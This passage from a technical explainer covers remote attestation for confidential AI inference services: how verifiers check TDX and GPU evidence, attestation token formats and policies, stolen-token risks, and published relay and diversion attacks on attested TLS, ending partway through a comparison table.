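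The standards for publishing reference values are unfinished. RFC 9334 leaves out the details, and a draft listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* adds them. For now, each verifier has its own way of loading reference values.

### The verifier's checks, in order

The verifier goes through the following checks for the processor's evidence:

1. **Certificate chain.** The verifier follows the certificates from the key that signed the evidence up to a manufacturer's root certificate that it stored in advance. Otherwise the operator could sign a report with a key of its own.
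2. **Revocation.** The verifier asks whether the manufacturer has withdrawn any certificate in the chain, for example after a key leaked.
3. **Signature.** The verifier checks that the certified key signed this report and that nobody has altered it since.
4. **Nonce.** The verifier compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent.
5. **Firmware security version.** The verifier looks up the reported versions in the manufacturer's list of versions with known flaws.
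6. **Debug flag.** The verifier confirms that debugging is off.
7. **Measurements.** The verifier compares the launch measurement and any runtime registers with its reference values.
8. **GPU state.** The verifier repeats the checks for each GPU, using NVIDIA's certificates and manifests, and confirms that the GPU started with verified firmware.
9. **Policy.** The verifier applies its owner's rules to everything it has learned and signs a result.

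The chain, revocation and signature checks come first because, until they pass, the operator could have forged the rest of the report. The order of the later checks matters less, since the evidence has to pass all of them.

Revocation checks are important for GPUs because their certificates can be valid for thousands of years. In an example from Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service checks TDX and GPU evidence together, the certificates used to verify the GPU's report expire on 31 December 9999. If a GPU's key leaks, NVIDIA can retire it only by revoking the certificate, and a verifier that skips the revocation check will keep accepting the key.

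The debug flag can also be misread. Lundblade and colleagues define five levels, from "enabled" to "disabled fully and permanently". "Disabled" means that debugging is off now, but someone may have used it earlier. "Disabled since boot" rules that out for the current session. A component does not inherit claims from the device that contains it, so the verifier has to check the debug status of each GPU as well as the processor's.

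Birkholz and colleagues allow measurements to be checked by equality, range, set membership, or comparison with another claim. For example, a model owner could require one exact launch digest, a firmware version of at least 11, one of three approved drivers, and the same nonce in every GPU's report.

The check of GPU state is the least complete. Neither the GPU's own report nor Intel's example results include the "ready" state, so software in the VM still has to confirm it.

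Azure Attestation, Microsoft's cloud verifier, lets customers write two kinds of rule. Authorisation rules run first and can make attestation fail, while issuance rules only add claims to the result. In one of Microsoft's samples for machines with a TPM, an issuance rule records whether boot debugging is off. A machine with debugging on still receives a signed token, with that claim set to "false", unless the customer has also written an authorisation rule that rejects it. A relying party that checked only the signature would accept that machine.

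### Passport and background check

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to get the verifier's result to the relying party, here the hospital. In the *passport* model, the operator's server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to the hospital, as a traveller gets a passport from one authority and shows it to another. In the *background-check* model, the server sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the result, as an employer checks a job applicant's references.

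| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| Who contacts the verifier | The operator's server | The relying party |
| What the server gives the relying party | A signed result | Evidence, which the relying party forwards without reading |
| Age of the result when used | Up to the token's lifetime | Usually seconds |
| If the verifier is down | Existing tokens work until they expire | New decisions stop |
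| Who receives the evidence | The verifier | The verifier and the relying party |

The passport model suits a service with many users. Suppose 50 hospitals each open one connection a minute to the same server. If tokens last five minutes, the server contacts the verifier 12 times an hour, and the hospitals make 3,000 checks an hour using only the verifier's public key. Under the background-check model, the verifier would handle all 3,000 checks.

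The weakness of the passport model is that the server holds the result and chooses when to show it. If the verifier's owner withdraws approval of a software version at 10:02, the operator can keep presenting a token issued at 10:00 until it expires. The hospital also has to decide in advance which verifiers it accepts, or the operator could choose a lenient one.

The background-check model suits the model owner's key service. The service rarely releases the key to the weights, and a wrong release would be serious, so a live check is worth the delay. The key service chooses the verifier, and policy changes reach it immediately. It can also run the verifier on the same machine, which removes the need for a separate protocol between them.

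One exchange can combine the patterns. In the CENSUS test on Google Cloud, the client checked the TDX quote itself, acting as both verifier and relying party, but for the GPU it accepted a token from NVIDIA's service as a passport. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a relying party that returns its background-check result to the server, which can then use it as a passport elsewhere.

### A common format for evidence and results

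Intel's quotes, AMD's reports and NVIDIA's GPU reports all have different binary layouts, so a relying party that reads all three needs a parser for each. RFC 9711 (Lundblade et al.) defines a common format for this information, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT). An EAT is a set of claims, each with a name and a value, inside a signed envelope.

The format has two encodings. The JSON form, a JSON Web Token (JWT), is text that most web software can already read. The CBOR form, a CBOR Web Token (CWT), is a compact binary equivalent for small devices. It replaces claim names with numbers, such as 265 for `eat_profile`.

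Some of the standard claims correspond directly to the verifier's checks:

| Claim | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `eat_nonce` | One or more nonces, each with at least 64 bits of randomness |
| `dbgstat` | One of the five debug levels |
| `measurements` | What the device measured |
| `manifests` | What the software's maker listed |
| `measres` | The outcome of comparing measurements with reference values |
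| `submods` | Claims or complete signed tokens for parts of the device |

An EAT can carry either evidence or a result, and the same claims may appear in both. The two can be distinguished by their signatures, since a device's key signs evidence and a verifier's key signs a result. TDX and SEV-SNP do not produce their evidence as EATs, so confidential AI services mostly use the format for results.

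RFC 9711 deliberately makes no claim mandatory, instructs receivers to ignore claims they do not understand, and sets no rules for how a verifier should appraise evidence. A verifier may compare a claim with reference values or copy it unchanged from the evidence into the result. The hospital can't tell which from the claim alone, so it has to read the verifier's documentation. A group that wants tokens to mean the same thing everywhere can write a *profile*, a document that specifies the required claims, the algorithms and the method of proving freshness.

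*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile for attestation results called EAR. It gives each attested component an overall status with four possible values: none (0), affirming (2), warning (32) and contraindicated (96). A "trustworthiness vector" breaks the status down into eight categories, including hardware, configuration and executables. The overall status can be no better than the worst category. In one of the draft's examples, a device has genuine hardware and a recognised identity but has loaded unauthorised code, so its status is contraindicated.

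EAR also keeps claims from the evidence separate from claims the verifier added, which removes the ambiguity in RFC 9711. It uses one nonce to show that the evidence is fresh and another to show that the result is fresh.

The status can still mislead, because an unchecked category does not lower it. In another example from the draft, a server has an Arm confidential VM whose status is "affirming", although identity is the only category with a value. The verifier had reference values for the platform but not for the program inside the VM, and the draft leaves the relying party to finish the appraisal. If the hospital looked only at the status, it would send patient records to an unidentified program.

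EAR is not yet a standard. In the May 2026 draft, the security considerations section is a placeholder, and the listed software libraries are at alpha stage or earlier.

### One composite token, claim by claim

Intel publishes an example of a composite token, a single result for a TDX VM and its GPUs. Intel's service checks the TDX quote and sends the GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks it and returns its own token. Intel's service then checks the certificate behind the NRAS token and places that token's claims inside the composite token. The main claims are below, with long values shortened.

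| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Intel Trust Authority | The verifier that issued the token |
| `iat`, `exp` | 20:42:17 and 20:47:17 UTC on 16 June 2026 | The token lasts 300 seconds |
| `tdx_mrtd` | 91eb2b44… | The VM's initial memory |
| `tdx_rtmr0` to `tdx_rtmr2` | 59dc57e1…, 70c3be9f…, 3142d247… | Virtual hardware and start-up software |
| `tdx_rtmr3` | Zeros | No software extended this register |
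| `tdx_mrseam` | 49b66faa… | Intel's TDX module |
| `tdx_is_debuggable` | false | The host cannot debug the VM |
| `attester_tcb_status` | OutOfDate | The platform lacks security updates |
| `attester_advisory_ids` | Six advisories | Published flaws that may affect the platform |
| `attester_runtime_data` | A nonce and a public key | Data that software in the VM supplied |
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | true | NVIDIA's verdict on all the GPUs together |
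| `hwmodel`, for each GPU | GB100 | A Blackwell chip |
| `measres`, for each GPU | success | The GPU's firmware matches NVIDIA's manifests |
| `secboot`, `dbgstat`, for each GPU | true, disabled | Secure start-up is on and debugging is off |
| `eat_nonce`, for each GPU | dfd20f0d… | The same nonce in both GPUs' reports |

Intel's service signed the token even though its status is `OutOfDate`, which means the server's firmware is missing updates. The signature shows that Intel appraised the server, but the relying party still has to check the status for the result.

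The zeros in `tdx_rtmr3` are harmless if the other registers already cover the model owner's container through a disk hash. But if software in the VM fetched the container after start-up, the token doesn't identify the inference program. The hospital needs the model owner's build instructions to tell which case applies.

The runtime data contains the nonce "aaaaa", evidently a placeholder. A real verifier should refuse a value that the operator could have predicted.

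The token also gives the GPU driver's version, 590.48.01, but evidence about the driver itself has to come from the TDX measurements.

The composite token does not by itself prove that the VM and the GPUs work together. Lundblade and colleagues explain that a device should place a component's signed token inside its own, because an attacker could substitute a good token from another device if the two travelled separately. Here, client software collects the two parts separately, and Intel's service, not the VM, joins them. The token shows only that both arrived in one request, so the link between them still depends on the measured software in the VM.

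### A policy that accepts the token

Intel's service uses Rego, a general-purpose language for writing policies. The Rego policy below accepts the example token. The model owner defines the three approved values as constants elsewhere in the policy. Before applying the policy, the relying party checks the token's signature, issuer and expiry.

```
import rego.v1

default match := false

match if {
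    input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable == false
    input.tdx.tdx_mrtd == approved_mrtd
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr1 == approved_rtmr1
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr2 == approved_rtmr2
    input.tdx.attester_tcb_status in {"UpToDate", "OutOfDate"}
    input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true
    count(input.nvgpu.claim_details) == 2
    every gpu in input.nvgpu.claim_details {
        gpu.measres == "success"
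        gpu.dbgstat == "disabled"
        gpu.secboot == true
    }
}
```

`match` becomes true only if all the conditions hold. If the operator starts the same VM with debugging allowed, `tdx_is_debuggable` changes from `false` to `true`. Even if every other claim stays the same, the first condition fails, `match` keeps its default of `false`, and the key service refuses the request.

The policy accepts `OutOfDate` only so that it fits Intel's example. If the model owner removes that value from the set, the policy rejects the token as published. A strict owner would remove it, but would then turn away servers whenever the operator is slow to install an update.

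The `count` line is needed because `every` is true of an empty list, and because the software that collects the evidence might leave a GPU out. The debug line compares the claim with `false`, so it also fails if the claim is missing. The line `not input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable` looks equivalent, but it would succeed if the verifier did not report the debug state.

Similarly, the policy requires `measres` to be "success" instead of only rejecting "fail". RFC 9711 uses "fail" for a failed comparison, but in another of Intel's examples the value is "comparison-fail". A policy that rejected only "fail" would pass that GPU on this check.

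In that example, GPU-0 passes, but GPU-1 fails because its measurements do not match NVIDIA's manifests, even though its signature is valid and its driver and VBIOS versions are the same as GPU-0's. A policy that checked only signatures and version numbers would accept both. Intel suggests that the relying party could take such a GPU out of service, but a model whose weights are split across both GPUs can't run safely on the good one alone.

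The policy leaves out `tdx_rtmr0`, which varies with events during start-up. A model owner that controls its cloud configuration closely could add it.

### Stolen and expired tokens

A *bearer token* is one that anyone can use by presenting it. Suppose the hospital accepts any valid token from Intel's service. An administrator at the operator copies a token from a network log at 20:43, starts an ordinary server with no TEE and presents the copy. The signature is valid and the measurements are right, so the hospital sends its records to the wrong machine. The token is evidence that an approved VM existed at 20:42, but not that this VM is the one presenting it.

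Expiry limits the damage. The thief in this example has until 20:47:17. Birkholz and colleagues give two tests, which a careful relying party applies together:

`time of use − time of issue < the relying party's own limit`

`time of use < the token's expiry time`

The time of use is when the hospital sends a record, not when it first accepted the token. A hospital that opens a connection at 20:46 and sends records over it until 21:30 passes the tests at the start but fails them from 20:47:17. It then has to request a new token or knowingly accept the longer window. The expiry time is optional in an EAR token, so the relying party also needs its own time limit.

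Both tests assume that the verifier's and the relying party's clocks roughly agree. If they don't, the relying party can send its own nonce and measure the time since then on its own clock. A third method uses epoch IDs, values that a central service periodically broadcasts to all parties. A server includes the latest value in its evidence, and a verifier accepts only recent values. The verifier then doesn't have to remember a nonce for every server, but an attacker who can delay the broadcasts can make old evidence look current.

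Shortening the lifetime can't solve the problem entirely, since software can copy and present a token in milliseconds. The stronger defence is for the token to name a key that the presenter must prove it holds:

1. Measured software in the VM generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. The software requests a quote with a hash of the public key in REPORTDATA.
3. The verifier checks the quote and the hash, and copies the public key into the token.
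4. The relying party sends a random challenge. The presenter signs it with the private key, and the relying party checks the signature against the public key in the token.

The administrator with the copied token fails at step 4. Alternatively, the relying party can skip the challenge and encrypt its secret with the public key in the token, so only the VM can read it.

Intel's example has a public key in `attester_runtime_data`, and Fossati and colleagues describe an optional claim for the same purpose, which the open-source verifier Veraison uses. The key protects the token only if the relying party checks that the presenter holds the matching private key. A library that checks only the signature and expiry time will treat the token as a bearer token. Even with proof of possession, an administrator who can relay the challenge to the genuine VM and return its answer will pass the check, unless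 the same key also protects the connection.

A stolen token can also reveal a machine's weaknesses. Birkholz and colleagues warn that knowing a device's firmware version helps an attacker choose an attack. Intel's example token lists six security advisories that the machine has not been patched for, along with identifiers for the machine, so the operator's logs should not hold such tokens in full.

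### Who runs the verifier

Everything the hospital concludes from a token depends on the verifier, and the hospital can choose between three kinds.

| Who runs it | Examples | What the hospital has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider | Azure Attestation | The provider's honesty about machines in its own cloud |
| A chip maker | Intel Trust Authority, NVIDIA's NRAS | The maker's online service and its signing key, as well as its chips |
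| The customer | Trustee or Veraison, both open source | The customer's own staff and the verifier's code, as well as the chip makers' certificates and manifests |

A cloud provider's verifier is the easiest to set up, because the provider has already built support for its own machines. If the operator in the example is that provider, the hospital is relying on the operator to verify its own machines. A customer-written policy on Azure does not change this, since Microsoft's software still determines which claims the policy receives.

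Using a chip maker's verifier for its own chips requires less additional trust, since a hospital that relies on TDX already depends on Intel's honesty. But the service is a new target for attackers, because a thief who stole the key that signs Intel's tokens could issue false results for any server without touching a chip.

Intel's service depends on NRAS to check the GPUs in a composite request. If NRAS is slow or down, Intel returns an error and no token, even when the TDX quote is valid. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, and the client then has to start again. Intel advises customers to build in retries and to supply their own NVIDIA access key. NVIDIA guarantees no level of service without one.

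Intel's service has an option to check GPU evidence with a local verifier instead of calling NRAS for each attestation. This is faster and gives the customer some independence from outages. The local verifier still relies on NVIDIA for the manifests and the revocation status, so NVIDIA still decides which firmware is good.

Self-hosting the whole verifier takes ongoing work. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues count 11 platform-specific modules in Trustee, a verifier from the Confidential Containers project. TDX and SEV-SNP each need two, because Azure wraps their evidence in its own formats. The modules parse data that an attacker may have written, and several depend on large C and C++ libraries, where parsing mistakes can let an attacker run code. The modules all run inside Trustee's process, so a flaw in the parser for one rare platform could let an attacker falsify results for all the others.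 Veraison limits this danger by running its modules as separate processes.

In the example, the hospital and the model owner want different things from the check and do not fully trust each other, so each should choose its own verifier. The model owner rarely decides on key releases and can run its own strict verifier. A small hospital will probably rely on a chip maker's service or pay an auditor to run a verifier for it.

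### Evidence that arrives with its own checking code

TrustMee, the system that Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built on top of Trustee, changes who supplies the platform-specific code. The server sends its evidence together with the program that checks it, or with an identifier that the verifier can use to fetch the program. The authors call this *self-verifying evidence*. The program is a WebAssembly component, a portable form of code that runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code can reach. The verifier works as follows:

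1. It hashes the component and notes who signed it, if anyone did.
2. It runs the component in the sandbox. The component parses the evidence, checks the signatures and certificates, and returns a list of claims.
3. It adds the component's hash and the signer's key to those claims, applies the policy and signs the result.

The operator could send a component that approves everything, so the component must be measured too, and the policy must name the components or signers it accepts for each platform. The policy then rejects claims from a false component, which has a different hash and lacks the right signature. The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the component's output. Otherwise a malicious component could return a claim that forged evidence came from TDX, and the verifier would apply the TDX policy to it.

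The sandbox protects the verifier. A component with a parsing bug can't reach the key that signs results or interfere with checks for other platforms. Each component can use only a limited amount of computation, and one from an unknown signer has no network access.

The approach can also cover software layers that ordinary verifiers cannot interpret. One TrustMee component reads the policy on which containers and commands the host may start in a confidential VM, confirms that the hardware evidence covers that policy, and lists the permitted images and commands as claims. Trustee on its own reports only the policy's hash. With those lists, the hospital could refuse any VM in which the operator may open a shell, which is the gap that Schambach and colleagues pointed out.

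Sadri Sinaki and colleagues timed 50 requests for each setting, with certificates and components already at hand. TrustMee's sandboxed SEV-SNP check took 3.67 times as long as Trustee's own code. When the verifier did the cryptography outside the sandbox, the ratio fell to 1.47, and the extra time was under 3 milliseconds. For TDX, the paper reports that TrustMee was 3.3% faster than Trustee's own code, but TrustMee used a faster checking library. Against ordinary code with the same library, TrustMee was 3.17 times slower. Compiling a component on first use adds a quarter to half a second. These delays matter little to a key service that makes a few decisions a day.

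The design shifts trust to the component's author. If AMD signed a component that misread AMD's reports, TrustMee would pass on the wrong claims, and the paper leaves open who should decide which signers to trust. The sandbox's compiler has also had two published flaws, in 2021 and 2023, that could have let code escape. For the hospital, the main gap is that Sadri Sinaki and colleagues wrote components for three processor technologies and two software layers but none for NVIDIA's GPUs. A verifier would still need separate code to check the GPUs that hold the weights.

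## Tying the attestation to the connection

A token that names a key lets the hospital encrypt a single secret for the approved VM. To send prompts all day, the hospital needs a secure connection that ends inside that VM. Most internet connections are secured with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" addresses, but a TLS certificate identifies a server only by name and gives no information about its software. *Attested TLS* adds attestation evidence, which identifies the software, and ties it to the connection, which the evidence alone does not identify. Since 2025, researchers have found flaws in most of the versions of attested TLS that engineers had built.

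### How both checks can pass on the wrong machine

Suppose an administrator at the operator has copied the private key of the service's TLS certificate, perhaps from a load balancer outside the TEE. The administrator redirects the hospital's traffic to an ordinary server that uses that certificate, so the certificate check passes. When the hospital asks for evidence, the false server forwards the request to the genuine VM and returns the reply, so the attestation check passes too. The hospital then sends a patient record. The false server reads it, forwards it to the genuine VM and returns the model's real answer, so the hospital doesn't notice the interception.

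Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call this an endpoint-substitution relay. It works because of how TLS 1.3, the current version, sets up its keys:

1. The client sends a nonce and a public number computed from a secret number that it has just chosen.
2. The server replies with a public number computed from its own new secret number. Each side combines its secret with the other's public number, and both arrive at the same shared secret.
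3. The server sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with the certificate's private key.
4. Both sides derive encryption keys from the shared secret and the messages, and confirm that their keys match.

In a toy version, each side raises 5 to the power of its secret number, divides by 23, and sends the remainder. It then raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret number, divides by 23 again, and keeps the remainder.

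| Connection | Secret numbers | Numbers sent | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital directly to the VM | 6 and 15 | 8 and 19 | 2 |
| Hospital to an attacker in the middle | 6 and 3 | 8 and 10 | 6 |
| The same attacker to the VM | 3 and 15 | 10 and 19 | 5 |

The attacker shares one secret with the hospital and another with the VM, so it can decrypt each message from one side and re-encrypt it for the other. Only the signature in step 3 prevents this. The signature covers the numbers sent, so the attacker cannot substitute its own 10 without the certificate's private key. An attacker with that key can impersonate the server on new connections but cannot decrypt connections that the real server set up, because each uses new secret numbers.

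### RA-TLS

Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, proposed a way to make the attested machine and the certificate's owner the same. They worked at Intel Labs with SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole VM. Their method, RA-TLS, has three steps:

1. When the program starts inside the TEE, it generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report's data field, as for a token that names a key.
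2. The program creates a TLS certificate for this key, puts the evidence in an extension field and signs the certificate itself.
3. When a client connects, it checks the evidence and compares the hash with the public key in the certificate. The handshake signature shows that the server holds the private key.

A fake server that only forwards evidence fails in step 3 because it does not hold the private key. RA-TLS needs no change to the TLS protocol, and the team built prototypes with three existing TLS libraries.

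The program produces its evidence before any client connects, so the evidence cannot contain a client's nonce. Sardar (2025) lists this lack of per-session freshness as a general limit of attesting before the handshake. RA-TLS also does without the usual certificate authority, the outside body that confirms who owns a domain name. Knauth and colleagues treat a link to a domain name as optional. Without that link, the hospital learns which program it has reached but not whose server runs it.

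### Attesting before, during or after the handshake

Attesting during the handshake adds the missing nonce. Cocos AI, a platform for running AI on confidential VMs, worked this way until 2026, and Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe its design. The client puts a 64-byte nonce in its first message, in the field that normally holds the server's name. Software in the VM generates a new key pair for this connection and requests a report containing:

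`SHA3-512(server's public key || nonce)`

The server sends the report inside its certificate, as in RA-TLS. The client recomputes the hash of the server's public key, checks the report, and abandons the handshake if the hash doesn't match or the report is invalid.

Attesting after the handshake leaves TLS alone. The two sides first open an ordinary connection, and the server then sends its evidence through it.

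| When the server produces evidence | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | One report serves many connections | No nonce from the client, so the evidence may be old |
| During the handshake | The client can refuse before the connection opens | The keys that will encrypt the client's data do not exist yet |
| After the handshake | The evidence can include a value derived from the finished handshake | The connection is open before the client has checked the server |

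### Diversion: approved software on somebody else's server

Two groups, both including Sardar, have analysed attested TLS with ProVerif, a program that takes a mathematical model of a protocol and either proves a security property or looks for an attack. The groups found different attacks.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports *diversion* attacks, in which an attacker redirects a client's connection to any server, anywhere, that runs the same software in a TEE. The attacks are possible because, in the protocols studied, the server sends evidence in place of an ordinary certificate, so the client never verifies the server's identity. The paper identifies this flaw in RA-TLS and in draft-fossati-tls-attestation, which was then a candidate internet standard for attesting during the handshake.

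Redirection alone does little harm if the other server's TEE is sound. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft that draws on the same research, describes a stronger attacker, who controls the network and has obtained the attestation key of any one machine. With that key, the attacker can sign a report stating that its own server runs the approved inference program. If the hospital accepts reports from any genuine chip made by the right manufacturer, it will accept this one and send its records to the attacker. This can happen even if the operator has done nothing wrong and its servers are secure.

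In ordinary TLS, this attacker would also need the private key of the service's certificate. An earlier presentation, *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025), reported that the candidate standard broke this server authentication. The hospital can restore it by requiring both a certificate for the service's name and valid evidence, backed by separate keys. It could also restrict which machines may attest, if it can obtain a reliable list of them.

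### Relay: seven ways to bind evidence, and seven failures

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied *relay* attacks, in which the attacker passes off genuine evidence from one machine as proof about another. They modelled a version of attestation during the handshake that already fixed the diversion flaw, so any attack they found would still work after that fix.

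The main property they tested is, in simplified form:

`client accepts evidence E with secret x, and server issues E with secret y  ⇒  x = y`

In the toy example, the hospital's secret is 6 and the VM's is 5, so a protocol that lets the hospital accept the VM's evidence violates the property. The study tests the property for three secrets, each harder to bind than the one before: the shared secret, the key that protects the client's last handshake message, and the key that encrypts the client's application data. This last key protects the hospital's records.

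The researchers tried seven values that a server could put in the report's data field. An *early exporter* is a number that both sides can derive from the client's first message.

| Value in the report | Designs that used it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, according to the study |
| Separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
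| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Contrast, Cocos AI, and a test implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early version of draft-fossati-tls-attestation |

All seven failed, but the attacks do not all need the same resources. If the report contains only a nonce, the attacker needs a position on the network and access to a genuine server, but not a leaked key. The attacker copies the hospital's nonce into its own request to the approved VM, receives fresh evidence and passes it back to the hospital.

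If the report also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. With that key, the attacker can sign a handshake that uses its own secret number, and the hospital's check of the hash still passes. The early exporter adds little because it covers only the client's first message and cannot show which server completed the handshake.

Exploiting the vulnerability that the researchers reported in Cocos AI requires a leaked key. According to *CVE-2026-33697*, its entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), the attacker must first extract the temporary TLS key from the TEE, through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time.

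An attacker could obtain the key in other ways. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet mention software that receives its key from outside at run time. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) adds faulty random number generators, which can produce predictable keys. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. The attestation report would still be valid in each case.

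Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but stress that the old Cocos AI protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE, and that stealing the key means first breaking the TEE's memory isolation. That is a fair limit on the attack, but a side channel that leaks only a few dozen bytes, too few to expose many patient records, could expose the TLS key and let an attacker read everything the hospital sends on the connection. Cocos AI generates a new key for each connection, so the attacker has to steal it during the handshake. Under RA-TLS, the evidence contains no client nonce, so an attacker who steals the key once can keep presenting the old evidence for as long as clients accept it, even after the program restarts and generates a new key. Keeping the TLS key in an isolated module would make the theft harder.

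The flaw's severity score is 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues point out that Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in a widely used TLS library, had the same score. The comparison can mislead, because anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) shows that the newer flaw's score assumes a complex attack with local access to the machine, and that much of the score comes from the damage a successful attack would do.

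### What the vendors did

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp messages in SEV-SNP virtual machines. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes an RA-TLS session between the user's phone and the TEE, in which the phone also checks the measurements against a third party's ledger. An audit by the security company Trail of Bits, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), found that the attestation lacked freshness and was not bound to Meta's own machines. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that, without freshness, an attacker who broke into one session could have replayed its report indefinitely from a false server anywhere in the world. Meta responded by adding the client's TLS nonce to every report.

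Trail of Bits considers the nonce enough to tie each report to one connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet disagree, because an attacker can forward a live nonce. The nonce does stop replay, so the disagreement is about relay. Meta's design is less clear. In July 2026, the researchers listed it as using the nonce alone. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues place Meta's updated specification among designs that use a nonce and the server's public key, which would mean that an attacker also needs a leaked key. They still call Meta's system vulnerable and list no advisory from the company.

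Edgeless Systems makes Contrast, which runs Kubernetes containers in confidential VMs. According to the September draft, Edgeless published an advisory titled "Remote attestation is susceptible to relay attacks" on 29 July 2026, with a severity score of 7.4, but Contrast remained vulnerable. The draft also lists a later Edgeless advisory, scored between 9.0 and 10.0, among the failures of attesting during the handshake. Judging by its title, that advisory is about a different problem, policies that fail to detect substituted container images, so the draft's tally of severe flaws makes attesting during the handshake look somewhat worse than it is.

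The researchers reported the flaw in Cocos AI's attested TLS in October 2025, and the vendor acknowledged it in December. The flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, and it remained after Cocos AI completely redesigned its attested TLS in version 0.7.0. NVD listed no available patch when it published the entry in March 2026. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* states that version 0.9.0 prevents the attack by binding evidence to the session's keys.

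In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each scored 9.1. According to one, Cocos AI's verifier could accept SEV-SNP evidence whose data field was empty or missing. This is a coding error, not a protocol flaw, but the effect is similar because a binding gives no protection if the client does not check it.

Other projects abandoned the approach. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its test implementation in July 2026, and draft-fossati-tls-attestation was withdrawn by its authors the next day. In September, Privasys, which develops software for TEEs, moved its TLS libraries to attestation after the handshake.

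### The case for attesting inside the handshake

An IETF working group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) continues to work on a standard. Sardar (2026) describes SEAT as the first IETF group whose charter includes formal analysis. One proposal before the group, draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation, keeps attestation in the handshake.

There are two main arguments for attesting during the handshake. The first is speed. Before the relay findings, Sardar also recommended this approach, arguing that attesting afterwards adds an exchange of messages and so a delay. The second is that the client can refuse a bad server before any application data flows. Miladinovic and colleagues warn that with a later check, the first bytes could leave before attestation finishes. Getting the result before the connection is usable leaves less room for a programmer's mistake.

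According to Sardar and colleagues, the new proposal changes the value that binds the evidence and adds a second attestation after the handshake, so that the client can check the server again later. They object that the binding value still contains no shared secret, so an attacker can still relay the evidence. The later attestation may prevent relaying, but they argue that the earlier one then adds only complexity. Other participants in SEAT have asked what the combination protects that attestation after the handshake alone does not.

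The critics have a stake in the outcome, since Sardar and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2025 that attests after the handshake. The two sides also overlap, as four of the new proposal's five writers worked with Sardar on TLS+RA, a 2025 design that does bind evidence to the session's shared secret. The main question is whether the proposal's early check is worth having if the client must attest the server again before relying on the connection. If the client will send something sensitive immediately, as the hospital does, an early refusal helps only when the check's result is reliable, and relaying undermines that reliability.

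Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet propose a repair inside the handshake that adds a binding value to the server's signature. This binds the evidence to the key that protects the client's last handshake message, but not to the key for application data, because that key depends on all handshake messages up to the server's final one, which the server sends after its evidence. They conclude that attestation during the handshake can probably never be bound to the application key.

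### Binding evidence to the session's secret

TLS 1.3 lets both ends of a connection compute an *exporter* value from the shared secret and the handshake messages. Neither end sends this value over the network, and two connections with different secrets produce different values. The hospital can use it as follows:

1. The hospital opens a TLS connection and checks the service's certificate in the ordinary way.
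2. The hospital sends a nonce over the connection.
3. Software in the VM computes the exporter value for this connection, puts a hash of the nonce and the value in the report's data field, and returns the signed report.
4. The hospital computes the exporter value at its own end, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the report.
5. If they match and the measurements are approved, the hospital sends its records.

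In the toy example, the attacker shares the secret 6 with the hospital and 5 with the VM. The VM's report contains a value derived from 5, but the hospital expects one derived from 6, so step 4 fails. It fails even if the attacker has stolen the certificate's private key, because that key lets the attacker sign messages but not make the two secrets equal. If the attacker only relays the encrypted messages, both ends have the secret 2 and the check succeeds, but the attacker can't read them.

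The binding works only if the measured software computes the value itself. If the software put any value a caller supplied into its reports, the attacker could request a report containing the hospital's value. The certificate check in step 1 is still useful because an attacker with a stolen attestation key could sign a report with the right exporter value on its own server.

The drawback is that the hospital must wait until step 4 has succeeded before sending any secret. Most programs start sending as soon as the TLS connection opens, so a developer has to add the wait. If the developer forgets, the first patient record goes out before the evidence arrives, and the connection otherwise works normally. The check also adds at least one round trip to the server, about 100 milliseconds on a slow international link, plus the time the hardware takes to sign a report.

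### What an attacker has to steal

Gu, Chen and colleagues compare attested connections by what an endpoint-substitution relay would require. Two combinations are enough:

`accepted service identity + control of an accepted TEE → attack succeeds`

`accepted service identity + copy of the attested private key → attack succeeds`

The attested private key is the secret that matches the public value in the evidence. Diversion corresponds to the upper line, and relaying with a leaked key to the lower one. If a design uses the same key for the service's certificate and for its evidence, an attacker who steals that key has both items and needs nothing else.

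| Design | Attested private key | Does stealing the certificate's key also supply it? | How long the binding lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with a certificate authority | The certificate's own key | Yes | Long-lived |
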